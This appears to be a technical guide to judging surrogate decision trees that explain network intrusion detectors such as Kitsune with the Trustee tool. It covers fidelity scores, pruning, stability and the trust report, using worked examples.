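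R-squared also depends on the mix of traffic, even when the tree and the detector stay the same. The bottom sum is largest when low and high scores are about equally common. The same tree with the same two predictions would score 0.54 if only 1% of the flows came from the high half, and 0.82 if 84% did. Moving the high scores further from the low ones also raises R-squared. With scores of 100 and 104 instead of 10 and 14, a single split would reach 0.999 while explaining no more of the variation within each group.

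### Agreement and F1 for classes

When the black box predicts classes, the simplest fidelity score is the share of inputs on which the tree and the black box agree. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023), a tool for exploring surrogates made of one-question trees, measures fidelity this way. The score has a weakness, because agreement is nearly always high when one class is rare.

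If the model flags 100 of 10,000 flows as attacks, a tree that never flags anything agrees with it on 99% of the flows. A tree that flags 50 of those 100 and nothing else agrees on 99.5%. The scores differ by only half a percentage point, even though the first tree reproduces none of the model's alarms and the second reproduces half.

F1 corrects for this by looking at one class at a time. For the flagged class, precision is the share of the tree's alarms that the model also raises, and recall is the share of the model's alarms that the tree also raises. F1 is their harmonic mean:

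F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second tree has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The first tree has no correct alarms, so its F1 counts as 0.

One can also calculate R-squared here by writing 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. If the model flags a share p of the inputs and the tree disagrees with it on a share d, then R² = 1 − d / (p(1 − p)). For the tree that flags nothing, p and d are both 0.01, so R² is 1 − 0.01/0.0099, or about −0.01. The score is slightly below 0 because the tree predicts 0 everywhere, while the best constant prediction is the average, 0.01.

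A model with several classes has several F1-scores, and the way of averaging them can bring the problem back:

| Score | Tree that flags none | Tree that misses 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 99% | 99.5% |
| R-squared | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| F1 on flagged flows | 0 | 0.67 |
| F1, both classes counted equally | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| F1, classes weighted by size | 0.985 | 0.994 |

Weighting each class's F1-score by class size gives the useless tree 0.985, because 99% of the weight falls on the benign class. Jacobs and colleagues define fidelity for classifiers as "the F1-score" without naming an average. The weighted and unweighted averages are identical on data with equal class sizes, such as their oversampled version of CIC-IDS-2017, but can be far apart on ordinary traffic.

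### Four detectors, two datasets

Jacobs and colleagues got high scores, but Kumar and Thing got much more varied results when they ran Trustee on four neural-network detectors, so trees may not copy most detectors well. Kumar and Thing used the Mirai recording and CIC-IDS-2017, and fitted each tree with a 30% sample. The table gives each tree's R-squared, with its number of nodes in brackets.

| Detector | Mirai, unpruned | Mirai, pruned | CIC-IDS-2017, unpruned | CIC-IDS-2017, pruned |
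|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 (133,377) | 0.721 (37) | 0.843 (78,819) | 0.919 (29) |
| HorusEye | −1.365 (45) | about 0 (1) | −0.956 (20,265) | −0.018 (241) |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 (5) | about 0 (1) | 0.929 (253) | 0.53 (25) |
| HELAD | 0.0 (26,289) | 0.0 (435) | 0.0 (19,607) | 0.0 (475) |

Even within a column, the rows aren't always comparable. For CIC-IDS-2017, ENIDrift's result comes from the Wednesday traffic only, and HELAD's from a subset of 301,000 packets.

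**The one-node trees.** The two scores of "about 0" would be the same for almost any detector. A tree with one node asks no questions and gives the same output for every input, namely the average of the outputs in its training sample. If that average is c, the formula reduces to

R² = −(b̄ − c)² / variance of the black box's outputs

This is 0 if c equals the average on the scoring data and slightly negative otherwise. Kumar and Thing's exact figures were −0.000001 for HorusEye and −0.0000000015 for ENIDrift, so c was within about a thousandth of a standard deviation of the average in both cases. Pruning therefore raised HorusEye's score from −1.365 to about 0 by removing the explanation altogether, not by improving it.

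The extent of the pruning is also odd, because ENIDrift's unpruned tree had three leaves and a limit of ten branches should have left it intact. Trustee's pruning function also has a setting for branch impurity, which may be the cause. Kumar and Thing call the loss of fidelity expected, but a drop from 0.715 to nothing on a three-leaf tree is a reason to check the pruning step before drawing conclusions about ENIDrift.

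A regression tree can't score below 0 on the data it was fitted to. Each leaf predicts the average of its own samples, and no other constant, including b̄, has a smaller squared error on those samples. HorusEye's negative scores must therefore come from a difference between the data used for fitting and scoring, or between the outputs recorded for each.

Overfitting is one such difference, and we can estimate how far it can lower the score. If a tree has memorised outputs that are unrelated to the features, its prediction for a new input is effectively an old output picked at random. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so R-squared is about −1. HorusEye's 20,265-node tree scored −0.956 on CIC-IDS-2017, close to what pure memorisation would give. Kumar and Thing suggest that HorusEye's unusual architecture is too complex for a tree to imitate.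 That may be right, but a mismatch between the rows and the recorded outputs would produce a similar score, and such a mismatch is easy to introduce when adapting research code.

Kumar and Thing take HELAD's R-squared of 0.0 to mean that the trees fit no better than the mean, but four trees with between 435 and 26,289 nodes are unlikely to all score exactly 0.0 because of poor fit. The reference outputs may instead have been identical. The formula's denominator is then 0, so R-squared has no finite value, and scikit-learn's function by default returns 1.0 for perfect predictions and 0.0 for any others. HELAD's outputs must have varied on the fitting data, since CART doesn't split a group whose outputs are all the same, but they may have been constant on the scoring data. If so, the zeros don't measure how well a tree can copy HELAD. Anyone repeating the experiment could test this by setting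 `force_finite` to False, which would make the function return minus infinity instead of 0.0 if the outputs were constant.

### Why pruning can raise the score

On Mirai, pruning lowered Kitsune's score, as one would expect from removing detail. The tree scored 0.721 with ten branches and 0.697 with three. The 133,377-node tree scored only 0.065 more than the 37-node one. On CIC-IDS-2017, however, pruning the tree from 78,819 nodes to 29 raised the score from 0.843 to 0.919.

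The detector with scores of 0, 2, 10 and 14 shows how this can happen. Suppose no feature predicts whether a low flow scores 0 or 2, or whether a high flow scores 10 or 14. An unpruned tree keeps splitting anyway, until each leaf holds a single memorised score. On new low flows, the tree is right half the time and off by 2 the rest of the time, so its average squared error is 2. On new high flows, it is right half the time and off by 4 the rest of the time, so the average is 8. The average over all flows is 5, which gives an R-squared of 1 − 5/32.75, or 0.85. Pruning back to the first split replaces the memorised scores with the averages 1 and 12, which halves the average squared error and raises R-squared to 0.92.

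These figures are close to Kitsune's by coincidence, but overfitting is a plausible explanation for Kitsune too. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smallest branches of a large tree often reflect decisions overfitted to the training data. Pruning can raise the score only on data that the tree hasn't seen, because on its own fitting data an unpruned regression tree always scores at least as high as any pruned version.

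### Two scores for the same detector and recording

Jacobs and colleagues also applied Trustee to Kitsune on the Mirai recording. Their unpruned tree had a fidelity of 0.99, compared with 0.786 for Kumar and Thing's. With three branches, the scores were 0.94 for Jacobs and colleagues and 0.697 for Kumar and Thing, which correspond to typical errors of a quarter of a standard deviation and more than half a standard deviation.

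The samples differed in their mix of traffic. Of the recording's roughly 760,000 packets, the first 120,000 are benign and the other 640,000 come from the attack period. Kumar and Thing took 30% of the dataset. If they sampled at random, about 16% of their packets came from the benign period and 84% from the attack period. Jacobs and colleagues first built a subset of 300,000 packets, balanced between benign and anomalous traffic. In the invented example, raising the share of high scores from 50% to 84% lowered R-squared from 0.92 to 0.82 with no change in the tree. A drop of that size would account for about half of the gap between the unpruned trees, although the real effect depends on how Kitsune's scores vary within each kind of traffic.

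The balanced subset of 300,000 packets needs 150,000 benign ones, more than the benign period contains. Jacobs and colleagues may have taken some from the attack period, when ordinary traffic continued, or repeated some packets. Repeating packets could have inflated the score in the same way as oversampling.

The detector may also have differed, because anyone repeating the work has to train Kitsune again, and a different training period or random start gives different anomaly scores. The pruned trees also differed in size for the same k. The three-branch tree drawn by Jacobs and colleagues has three leaves, while the one drawn by Kumar and Thing has ten.

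More important for a reader of the trees, the two studies found different leading features. Both splits in Jacobs and colleagues' tree are on packet counts, so they concluded that Kitsune mainly responds to traffic volume. Kumar and Thing list two correlations between streams of packet sizes ahead of a packet count. Jacobs and colleagues tested their conclusion on Kitsune itself by altering the traffic, so it doesn't rest on the fidelity score alone. Without such a test, an analyst with both trees would have no firm basis for choosing between them. The higher score wouldn't show which tree to trust, because the scores come from different samples.

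Reports of fidelity should include the dataset, sampling and tree size. Another team could try to reproduce the result "a three-leaf tree has an R-squared of 0.94 on a balanced sample of 300,000 packets from the Mirai recording", but "Kitsune's tree has a fidelity of 0.94" is too vague to check.

### How to judge a score

Fidelity should be measured on data set aside before any oversampling or fitting, preferably as whole recording sessions. This held-out data should have the same mix of traffic that the detector will receive in use, because both R-squared and averaged F1 change with the mix. A second score on balanced data helps show whether the tree handles rare attacks, as long as the two scores are labelled separately. If the score is near 1 on the fitting data but much lower on the held-out data, the tree has memorised outputs.

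The next step is to compare the score with that of a constant prediction. For numbers, R-squared already includes this comparison. For classes, the baseline is a tree that always predicts the most common class, and its F1 should appear next to the real tree's. In the example with 100 flagged flows, a size-weighted F1 of 0.994 looks much less impressive beside a baseline of 0.985. A tree with one split is a good second baseline. If it scores 0.92, most of any larger tree's score comes from one easy distinction.

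The next step is to break the score down by class. The classification example in Trustee's documentation prints precision, recall and F1 for every class, with the black box's outputs as the reference. Individual leaves can be scored too. In *REASONX*, a tool for querying decision trees, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) define fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same output as the leaf. This suits an expert who wants to rely on one particular rule. The estimate should come from held-out data, because an unpruned tree normally has 100% fidelity at every leaf on the data used to fit it.

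Leaf scores and class scores reveal different errors. In the tree that misses 50 of the model's 100 alarms, the attack leaf has a fidelity of 100%, since the model flags every flow that reaches it. The benign leaf has a fidelity of 99.5%, because the model flags only 50 of its 9,950 flows. Both leaf scores are high, even though recall on the flagged class is only 50%. Conversely, a class can have good recall even if one of its small leaves is nearly always wrong.

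For numeric outputs, R-squared is of little use within a leaf, since a leaf's output is constant and can't score above 0. Two better measures are the typical error in the detector's own units and the share of samples whose black-box output falls on the same side of the alarm threshold as the leaf's prediction. A residual plot shows the same information for the whole tree, with the tree's output on the horizontal axis and the black box's output minus the tree's on the vertical axis. A good copy gives a thin band around zero. The one-split tree would give two columns of points, at 1 and 12, with the second spread twice as wide as the first. Marking the alarm threshold shows whether the errors are large where they would change a decision. The plot also shows whether a few extreme black-box outputs dominate R-squared, which can happen because squaring gives one error of 100 the same weight as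 10,000 errors of 1.

No single cut-off separates good scores from bad ones. Kumar and Thing advise practitioners to compare detectors only if their fidelity is above "a certain minimum threshold", but they don't give a number, and any number would mean different things on different mixes of traffic. The right level also depends on the expert's claim. A claim about how a detector treats most traffic requires a high score on most traffic. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that a heavily pruned tree with poor overall fidelity can still contain one branch that covers nearly all samples of a class, which may be enough to raise a suspicion about that class. Even a perfect score only establishes that the tree's outputs match the model's on the scored inputs, and the model may have reached its outputs differently from the tree.

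### Unequal fidelity across groups

An average can also hide poor agreement on groups other than classes, such as device types. Suppose 90% of a network's flows come from laptops and 10% from cameras. If a tree agrees with the detector on 99% of the laptop flows and 79% of the camera flows, its overall agreement is 97%. Someone who uses the tree to understand alarms about cameras would be relying on a much worse copy of the detector than the 97% suggests.

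Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps in four datasets about people, covering income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They compared groups by sex or race. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression as black boxes, and copied both with several kinds of surrogate, including small decision trees. They split the data into separate parts for training the black box, training the surrogate, tuning it and testing.

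Their first measure is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group, which would be 18 percentage points in the laptop and camera example. Their second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. For trees that copied the neural network on the bar-exam data, fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 11.5 points below the overall figure, and the mean difference between groups was 7.4 points. On the other three datasets, the mean difference for trees copying the neural network was between 2.0 and 3.4 points. For trees copying the logistic regression on the reoffending data, the difference was only 0.1 points, so large gaps aren't inevitable.

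The size of the gap also depended on the score. For trees copying the logistic regression on the intensive-care data, the gap between the sexes was 1.2 points in plain agreement but 8.1 points in AUROC, which measures how well the tree ranks the cases that the black box calls positive above the rest. Deaths are rare in this dataset, so plain agreement can again be high even when the tree copies the rare outputs badly.

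Balagopalan and colleagues oversampled the smaller groups until all groups were the same size, but found no reliable benefit for their trees. Oversampling looked promising for the neural network on the intensive-care data, but made the gap considerably larger for the logistic regression on the same data. The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest, which helps explain why oversampling doesn't consistently work. In another experiment, they kept only the bar-exam features that carried no information about race. The gaps fell to zero, but only because every model then gave the same output for everyone.

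They also prove a result about using a tree to compare how a detector treats two groups. For each group, the tree's average output equals the black box's average output plus the tree's average signed error. The difference between groups in the tree's output is therefore wrong by exactly the difference between the two average errors. Suppose the detector flags 10% of camera flows and 4% of laptop flows, while the tree flags 4% of both. The tree's average error is −6 percentage points for cameras and 0 for laptops, so the tree hides the detector's 6-point difference in treatment. Errors that cancel out within a group don't distort this comparison, but they still make individual rules unreliable.

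These experiments didn't involve network traffic, but the calculation needs only a label for each group. In a network audit, the groups could be device types, sites, protocols or recording days. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the scores and leave out any with too few samples to give a stable score.

### Choosing a detector by its fidelity

Kumar and Thing propose using fidelity to help choose which detector to deploy. Since a buyer also wants a detector that catches attacks, they suggest a weighted sum:

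score = w × F1 + (1 − w) × fidelity

F1 here measures the detector's accuracy, averaged over different kinds of attack. The buyer sets w between 0 and 1 according to how much detection matters compared with explainability.

One weakness is that the two parts have different scales, since R-squared can go below 0 and F1 can't. If HorusEye had an F1 of 0.99 and w were 0.5, its combined score on Mirai would be −0.19 with the unpruned tree and 0.50 with the pruned one, even though the detector would be the same and the pruned tree explains nothing. Replacing negative R-squared values with 0 would fix this case, but fidelity would still depend on the mix of traffic, which in the invented example lowered the same tree's fidelity from 0.92 to 0.82.

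More seriously, high fidelity can be a symptom of a bad detector. A tree can easily copy a shortcut, because a shortcut often comes down to a few thresholds. The VPN classifier, with its near-perfect test scores and three-question tree, would rank near the top at any value of w. A detector that had learned something more complicated about encrypted traffic would probably rank lower, because it would need a larger tree that lost fidelity when pruned. Fidelity is better used to decide whether a tree is worth reading. The choice of detector should then depend on what an expert finds in the tree and on tests of the detector.

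## Limiting the tree's size and checking its stability

A tree can match its black box almost perfectly and still be too large to read. The unpruned tree that Jacobs and colleagues extracted from their random forest for CIC-IDS-2017 had 899 nodes. Each question has two outcomes, so 450 of those nodes are leaves, and each leaf gives one rule. The tree that Kumar and Thing extracted from Kitsune had 66,689 rules, the longest with 70 conditions. At one minute per rule, an expert would need seven and a half hours to read the random forest's tree and 46 days without a break to read Kitsune's.

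Pruning shrinks these trees drastically. The table shows what it did to Kumar and Thing's tree for Kitsune on the Mirai recording.

| Tree | Nodes | Leaves | Depth | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 133,377 | 66,689 | 70 | 0.786 |
| k = 10 | 37 | 19 | 13 | 0.721 |
| k = 3 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 0.697 |

Even going from 37 nodes to 19 cost only 0.024 of R-squared.

A small tree can still mislead if its structure is due to chance. Trustee fits its trees to random samples, so an expert also needs to know whether another sample would have produced a different explanation.

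### Four ways to limit the size

The simplest limit is a maximum depth, which stops every path after a fixed number of questions. A tree of depth 4 can have up to 16 leaves, but it often has fewer because many trees split off one class at a time. In the Heartbleed tree, the root separates Heartbleed from everything else, and the next two questions each separate one password-guessing attack. A tree that continued like this would need a depth of 13 to isolate all 14 classes, though it would have only 14 leaves. With a maximum depth of 4, it would isolate four classes and leave the other ten in one leaf.

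A maximum number of leaves avoids this problem. CART keeps splitting whichever leaf offers the largest drop in impurity until it reaches the limit, so it can build one long path if the largest drops are there. But both limits stop the tree while it is growing, so CART can miss important branches. It may never reach a very useful question because the question above it reduces impurity only slightly.

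Cost-complexity pruning and top-k pruning both grow the full tree, then cut it back. In an invented example, the full tree matches a black box on all 1,000 sampled flows, including 20 that the black box labels as beaconing (an infected machine contacting its attacker).

```
packets per second > 200                  -> flood     (300 flows)
packets per second <= 200
    mean packet size > 60 bytes           -> benign    (550 flows)
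    mean packet size <= 60 bytes
        destination port <= 1024          -> scan      (90 flows)
        destination port > 1024
            duration <= 10 seconds        -> benign    (40 flows)
            duration > 10 seconds         -> beaconing (20 flows)
```

Cost-complexity pruning charges a price for every leaf. It looks for the subtree T with the lowest total cost:

cost(T) = R(T) + α × (number of leaves in T)

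R(T) is the tree's error, here the share of flows on which it differs from the black box, and α is the penalty per leaf. At α = 0, the full tree has the lowest penalized error. At α = 0.03, its penalized error is 0 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. Replacing the duration question with a leaf labelled benign mislabels the 20 beaconing flows but lowers the penalized error to 0.02 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.14.

The algorithm doesn't have to try every subtree. For each question t, it calculates how much error each saved leaf would add if t became a leaf:

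g(t) = (error with t as a leaf − error of the subtree below t) / (leaves in that subtree − 1)

The duration question has the lowest value, 0.02/1 = 0.02, compared with 0.06/2 = 0.03 for the port question, 0.11/3 = 0.037 for the packet-size question and 0.41/4 = 0.10 for the root. Scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* calls the question with the lowest value the "weakest link", and the algorithm removes it first. It then recalculates the values for the smaller tree, and the port question rises to 0.04, so any α between 0.02 and 0.04 gives the same four-leaf tree. Scikit-learn's version uses the impurity of the leaves as R, and its example chooses α by comparing scores on validation data.

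Top-k pruning ranks the branches by how many samples they classify and keeps the k largest. With k = 3, it keeps the branches with 550, 300 and 90 flows. Their coverage, the share of samples they classify, is 94%. The two small branches collapse into a stub, because the port question still needs an outcome for ports above 1024. If the stub takes the majority label of its 60 flows, which is benign, the result is the same four-leaf tree that cost-complexity pruning produced. That tree agrees with the black box on 98% of the flows but never predicts beaconing.

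Cost-complexity pruning and top-k pruning can keep different branches. A regression tree may split 500 packets with nearly identical scores into two groups of 250. Cost-complexity pruning would remove that split early because it barely reduces the error, whereas top-k pruning would count both halves as large branches. Conversely, if a tree divides a region that holds most of the traffic into dozens of tiny leaves, top-k pruning ranks none of them highly.

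Stubs are also the reason k is not the number of leaves. Kumar and Thing's three-branch tree for Kitsune has ten leaves and a depth of 9. A path of nine questions has one side exit per question plus its own end, which makes ten leaves, so all nine questions must lie on a single path. The ten-branch tree for HELAD on the same recording still had 435 nodes and a depth of 94. The setting k limits the number of rules the expert has to read but not their length.

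Trustee's fitting function accepts all four limits, so a user can combine top-k pruning with a maximum depth. Only top-k is on by default. The pruning function sets its limit on branch impurity to 0.1, and this limit may have cut ENIDrift's three-leaf tree to a single node. With two classes, a leaf reaches a Gini index of 0.1 when about 5% of its samples belong to the smaller class. For a regression tree, impurity is a squared error in the detector's own units, so the same setting could be lenient for one detector and very strict for another.

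### How the four methods compare

Jacobs and colleagues compared the methods on the Heartbleed random forest by plotting fidelity against the number of branches. Limiting the maximum depth did worst. The other three methods performed similarly, although cost-complexity and top-k pruning did somewhat better than limiting the number of leaves, especially at fidelities of 0.9 and above.

Since the differences were so small, they recommend top-k pruning for a practical reason. The user sets k to the number of branches they are willing to inspect, whereas α controls the size only indirectly. Other methods can offer the same convenience. A maximum number of leaves is just as direct, and *prune.tree*, an R function, lets the user request a cost-complexity tree with a given number of leaves. Top-k pruning does add an order for reading the rules, starting with those that classify the most samples.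 The comparison also covers only one model, and its tree may suit some methods better than others.

Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Self-Driving Networks with Machine Learning* (2022), gives further evidence that most of the 899 nodes contribute little. In it, he limited Trustee, Trepan and dtextract to 200 nodes each. On the random forest, Trustee's tree had a fidelity of 0.99, compared with 0.75 for Trepan's and 0.24 for dtextract's. On the VPN classifier, Trustee needed only 7 nodes for a fidelity of 1, and Trepan reached 0.99 with 9. Dtextract used all 200 and reached 0.55, perhaps because the inputs it generates are a poor match for network data. But 200 nodes still means 100 rules, so limiting a tree's size without losing fidelity doesn't necessarily make it short enough that an expert will read it.

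### Rare attacks and the smallest branches

Top-k pruning ranks branches by sample count, so branches for rare attacks rank lowest. Jacobs and colleagues say that users can ignore the smallest branches when explaining a model's most important decisions. In security, though, the most important decisions may be rare ones. In the thesis, Jacobs acknowledges that classes with few samples appear less often in the tree, which makes Trustee worse at explaining them.

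Jacobs and colleagues note that one branch can cover nearly all of a class, but the branch must first survive pruning, and it is ranked by its total number of samples, not its share of the class. A branch that captures every Heartbleed flow in an ordinary mix of traffic would still rank far down the list.

Jacobs and colleagues also say that users can raise k. For a rare attack, k might have to be in the hundreds, which brings back the problem pruning was meant to solve. They add that running Trustee again with a larger k will typically prune a different tree, because the sampling is random. The software package's `prune` function avoids this by applying a new k to the best tree from the existing run, so the user can look further down the same list.

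Jacobs and colleagues' most effective answer is to balance the data before fitting the tree. Balancing made Heartbleed visible, but it also changed what the ranking of branches measures. When every class holds about 7% of the samples, a class can have a branch near the top only if one rule captures nearly all of it. A class that needs ten rules has its 7% spread over ten small branches. The ranking therefore favours classes that are easy to isolate, which is useful for finding shortcuts but makes the top branches a poor summary of the whole model. The three branches in the published Heartbleed tree cover only 21% of the balanced samples, and Jacobs and colleagues draw the rest of the tree, which holds the other 79%, as an ellipsis.

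A simple alternative is to keep the largest branch for each class. For CIC-IDS-2017, this would give 14 rules, including one for Heartbleed if the full tree has a Heartbleed branch, without copying any samples. Trustee has no setting for this, but its function for listing the top branches returns each branch's class and sample count, so a user can request a long list and sort it by class. The function that returns the final explanation also returns the full and pruned trees, so the user can check which classes pruning removed.

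Another way to keep the tree small is to have it explain only part of the model's input space. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. Coverage here means the size of the region the surrogate is meant to model, not the share of samples that a branch classifies. In their toy example, a tree with seven leaves and a depth of 5 matches a black box on 92% of points across the whole input space. For a smaller region, they argue, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could reach the same 92%. They also fitted trees to smaller and smaller circles around one point, and the trees became simpler while keeping good fidelity.

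The drawback is that the explanation applies to fewer inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the surrogate with more coverage when fidelity and complexity are equal, since an accurate tree for a tiny region is of little use. For a rare attack, narrower coverage may be acceptable. An analyst could fit a tree only to encrypted web traffic, where Heartbleed occurs, instead of to all the detector's traffic. The attack would be less rare within that subset, and the tree wouldn't use leaves on unrelated floods and port scans.

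### Choosing the tree that agrees most with the others

Trustee's last step compares the pruned trees by agreement, which is the share of inputs on which two trees give the same output.

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C. A and B agree on 95% of inputs, A and C on 93%, and B and C on 80%.

| Tree | Agreement with the other two | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.875 |
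| C | 0.93 and 0.80 | 0.865 |

Trustee returns A, which has the highest mean. The published algorithm does not use fidelity to make this choice, so it returns A even if C copies the black box slightly better.

To see whether this step was necessary, Jacobs and colleagues switched off the outer loop and ran Trustee 50 times on the Heartbleed random forest, with k = 10 and 593,123 samples per tree. Mean agreement was high for most of the 50 trees but fell to about 80% for a few, so a user who ran Trustee only once might have received one of the trees with lower agreement.

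The thesis gives the pairwise scores for 30 trees from such a test. Trees 11, 13, 15 and 17 agree closely with each other, scoring between 0.94 and 1.00, but they score only between 0.74 and 0.88 with the other 26 trees. This grouping can't be seen in the averages. Trustee seems to have found a second, less common way of copying the same forest, since four random failures would also disagree with each other. Pruning may be responsible, because two trees that lose different classes will disagree on nearly all the traffic in those classes.

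Choosing the tree with the highest mean agreement amounts to a majority vote between such groups. Four of the 30 trees (13%) were in the smaller group, so a single round would return one of its trees about 13% of the time. If the rounds were independent, this group would outnumber the other in about 2% of runs with five rounds and in fewer than 0.1% with ten. The *Trustee* package uses five rounds by default, but the sample code on its PyPI download page uses ten. The real risk is probably somewhat higher, because the rounds share a dataset that earlier rounds have changed.

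The vote does not establish that the larger group is right. Both groups might describe the black box equally well on different classes, and the expert would then learn more from seeing a tree from each. The package's `get_stable` function can prevent this because, by default, it discards every tree with a mean agreement below 0.9. Setting the threshold to 0 keeps all the trees.

High agreement, like high fidelity, can come from the common classes alone. If neither tree ever predicts Heartbleed, a rare attack, the two agree perfectly on that class. Jacobs measured agreement as the F1-score between two trees' outputs on held-out data. One pair scored 0.92 with one tree as the reference and 0.88 with the other. This can happen if the calculation weights each class by its size in the reference tree's outputs, in which case rare attacks would count for very little.

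### The same outputs from different rules

Agreement compares only a tree's outputs, not the rules an expert reads. Jacobs found that his trees' decisions were stable but their root-to-leaf rules were not. The root changed from run to run, and trees used different but correlated features to make similar decisions. He tried two measures of tree structure, including the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another, but rejected both because they did not capture what the trees meant.

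His choice is reasonable if the two features are interchangeable. An expert learns much the same thing from packets per second over ten seconds as over one minute. But correlated features can have different meanings. If every attack in a dataset is fast and comes from one address range, a tree that splits on speed and a tree that splits on addresses will give identical outputs, even though an expert would find the first reassuring and the second alarming. Jacobs also applied Trustee to the network that distinguished stars from moons by their position. One tree used only two pixels, and he notes that repeated runs would yield hundreds of different trees, all with perfect fidelity.

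*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) uses a stricter test, which counts a method as stable only if it divides the inputs in the same way after refitting on slightly different data. One way to measure this is the Rand index, the share of input pairs that both trees place in the same leaf or both place in different leaves. Suppose one tree puts flows 1 and 2 in one leaf and flows 3 and 4 in another, while a second tree groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. If every leaf predicts "attack", the trees make the same prediction for all four flows, but they treat only two of the six pairs alike, so their Rand index is 0.33. The number of leaves affects this index, so the paper compares only trees with the same number of leaves.

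To measure stability, Kumar and Thing ran each explanation method several times, listed the most important features from each run, and calculated the average share of features that two lists had in common. For SHAP, the local explanation tool, they first averaged the scores over many samples.

| Method | Kitsune | HorusEye | ENIDrift | HELAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.200 |
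| SHAP | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.133 | not run |

SHAP was more stable than Trustee on Kitsune and ENIDrift, and the two methods tied on HorusEye. Kumar and Thing write in their results section that SHAP "fares slightly better", which matches their numbers, but they write in their conclusion that Trustee is the more stable method.

HorusEye got a perfect stability score on this recording because its pruned tree was a single node, which stays the same every time but explains nothing. Stability is therefore worth measuring only for trees that have already passed a fidelity check.

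ENIDrift has the opposite problem. Its unpruned tree had reasonable fidelity, but its important features hardly ever recurred, perhaps because many combinations of the 200 numbers that describe each packet carry the same information. Two lists of ten features picked at random from 200 would have an average overlap of 0.05, so its score of 0.033 is about what chance would produce.

Kitsune's score may understate its stability. Its 115 features are 23 statistics, each calculated over five time windows, so two runs can count as disagreeing when they differ only in the window used for the same statistic. Grouping these near-duplicates before comparing the lists would separate harmless substitutions from changes that alter the explanation. The score also covers only repeated runs in one setup, so it doesn't reflect the different leading features that Jacobs and colleagues found.

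A tree's structure becomes more stable when each split is based on more data. *Approximation Trees* (2018) copied the same random forest 100 times with two methods. With the baseline method, almost every six-layer tree was unique in its features and thresholds. The other method kept generating inputs until each split could be chosen with confidence, and it produced a small number of recurring trees. Bastani and colleagues also prove a result suggesting that dtextract's trees should become more stable as the number of generated inputs grows.

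Smaller trees also tend to vary less. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) trains neural networks with a penalty that favours networks a small tree can copy. With a strong penalty, seven of ten training runs produced trees with the same structure, and the other three trees were similar. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. But this method changes the black box, so it can't help an auditor who has to examine a detector as it is.

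Stability can also be tested by making small changes to the input. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for internet-connected devices, slightly alters a flow's continuous features and measures how much the explanation changes. It accepts only alterations that leave the predicted class unchanged and move the model's confidence in an attack by at most 0.05. With a surrogate tree, one can check whether the altered flow lands on a different branch. The invented tree above classifies a slow flow with a mean packet size of 61 bytes as benign because of its packet size. At 59 bytes, it could still classify the flow as benign, but because of its port and duration.

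Raising M, the number of samples per tree, can make Trustee's trees look more stable than they are. It is the obvious way to steady them because Trustee, unlike the method in *Approximation Trees*, can't generate more inputs. But as M approaches the size of the whole dataset, the samples become nearly identical and so do the trees, even if traffic from another week would have produced different rules. A stricter test of stability is to fit separate trees to separate recording sessions with the same kinds of traffic, then compare both the trees' outputs and the features they use.

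## Producing and reading the trust report

The trust report presents the surrogate tree with the other information an expert needs to judge it. The `TrustReport` class in the Trustee package builds the report from a model and a labelled dataset, then prints a summary and saves a set of plots.

### What the report contains

According to Trustee's reference pages, the report class first splits the data (70% for training by default) and scores the black box against the true labels. It then extracts a surrogate tree and prunes it to its top k branches. For comparison, it also tries cost-complexity pruning and limits on depth and number of leaves, each at several settings. Finally, it removes the most important features round by round, retraining the black box each time. It can optionally analyze individual branches and stability.

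The black box's own scores help the reader confirm that the report describes the right model. For the VPN classifier, slides from a 2023 talk by Jacobs and colleagues list a published F1-score of 0.99 but only 0.959 for their reproduction. An auditor who sees such a gap should first check whether the two models are the same.

Trustee can also list the tree's top features, branches and nodes. For each feature, it gives the number of samples the feature helps classify, and for each branch, the conditions, predicted class and sample count. For each node, it gives the threshold and shows how the node divides the samples of each class.

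The order of the node list can mislead. According to the documentation, Trustee ranks nodes by

samples × |impurity of the left group − impurity of the right group|

If a question splits 1,000 flows into two pure groups, both impurities are 0, so its score is 0. A question that leaves one group pure and the other mixed scores higher, even though it separates the classes worse. A perfect shortcut at the root could therefore rank last in this list, so it is safer to start from the drawing of the tree.

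The user should also supply `feature_names`, which is empty by default. The tree that Jacobs extracted from the stars-and-moons network, for example, has two splits, on X9233 and X30129. A reader can't interpret these labels without working out that they are pixels in the upper-left and lower-left quarters of the picture.

### Settings and their cost

| Setting | Default | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
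| `max_iter` | 10 | rounds of feature removal | one retraining and one new surrogate per round |
| `num_pruning_iter` | 10 | settings tried for each of the three other pruning methods | 30 steps in total |
| `skip_retrain` | False | leaves the black box as it is when True | saves all retraining |
| `analyze_branches` | False | examines individual branches | one step per leaf |
| `analyze_stability` | False | compares surrogates from repeated runs | more comparisons between trees |
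| `is_classify` | True | chooses plots for classes or for numbers | none |

With the defaults, the progress bar has 44 steps: four single steps, 30 for pruning and ten for feature removal. Branch analysis adds 100 more, because the package assumes the tree has 100 leaves unless the user sets a limit. That number can be far too low, as the unpruned tree for the CIC-IDS-2017 random forest had 450 leaves.

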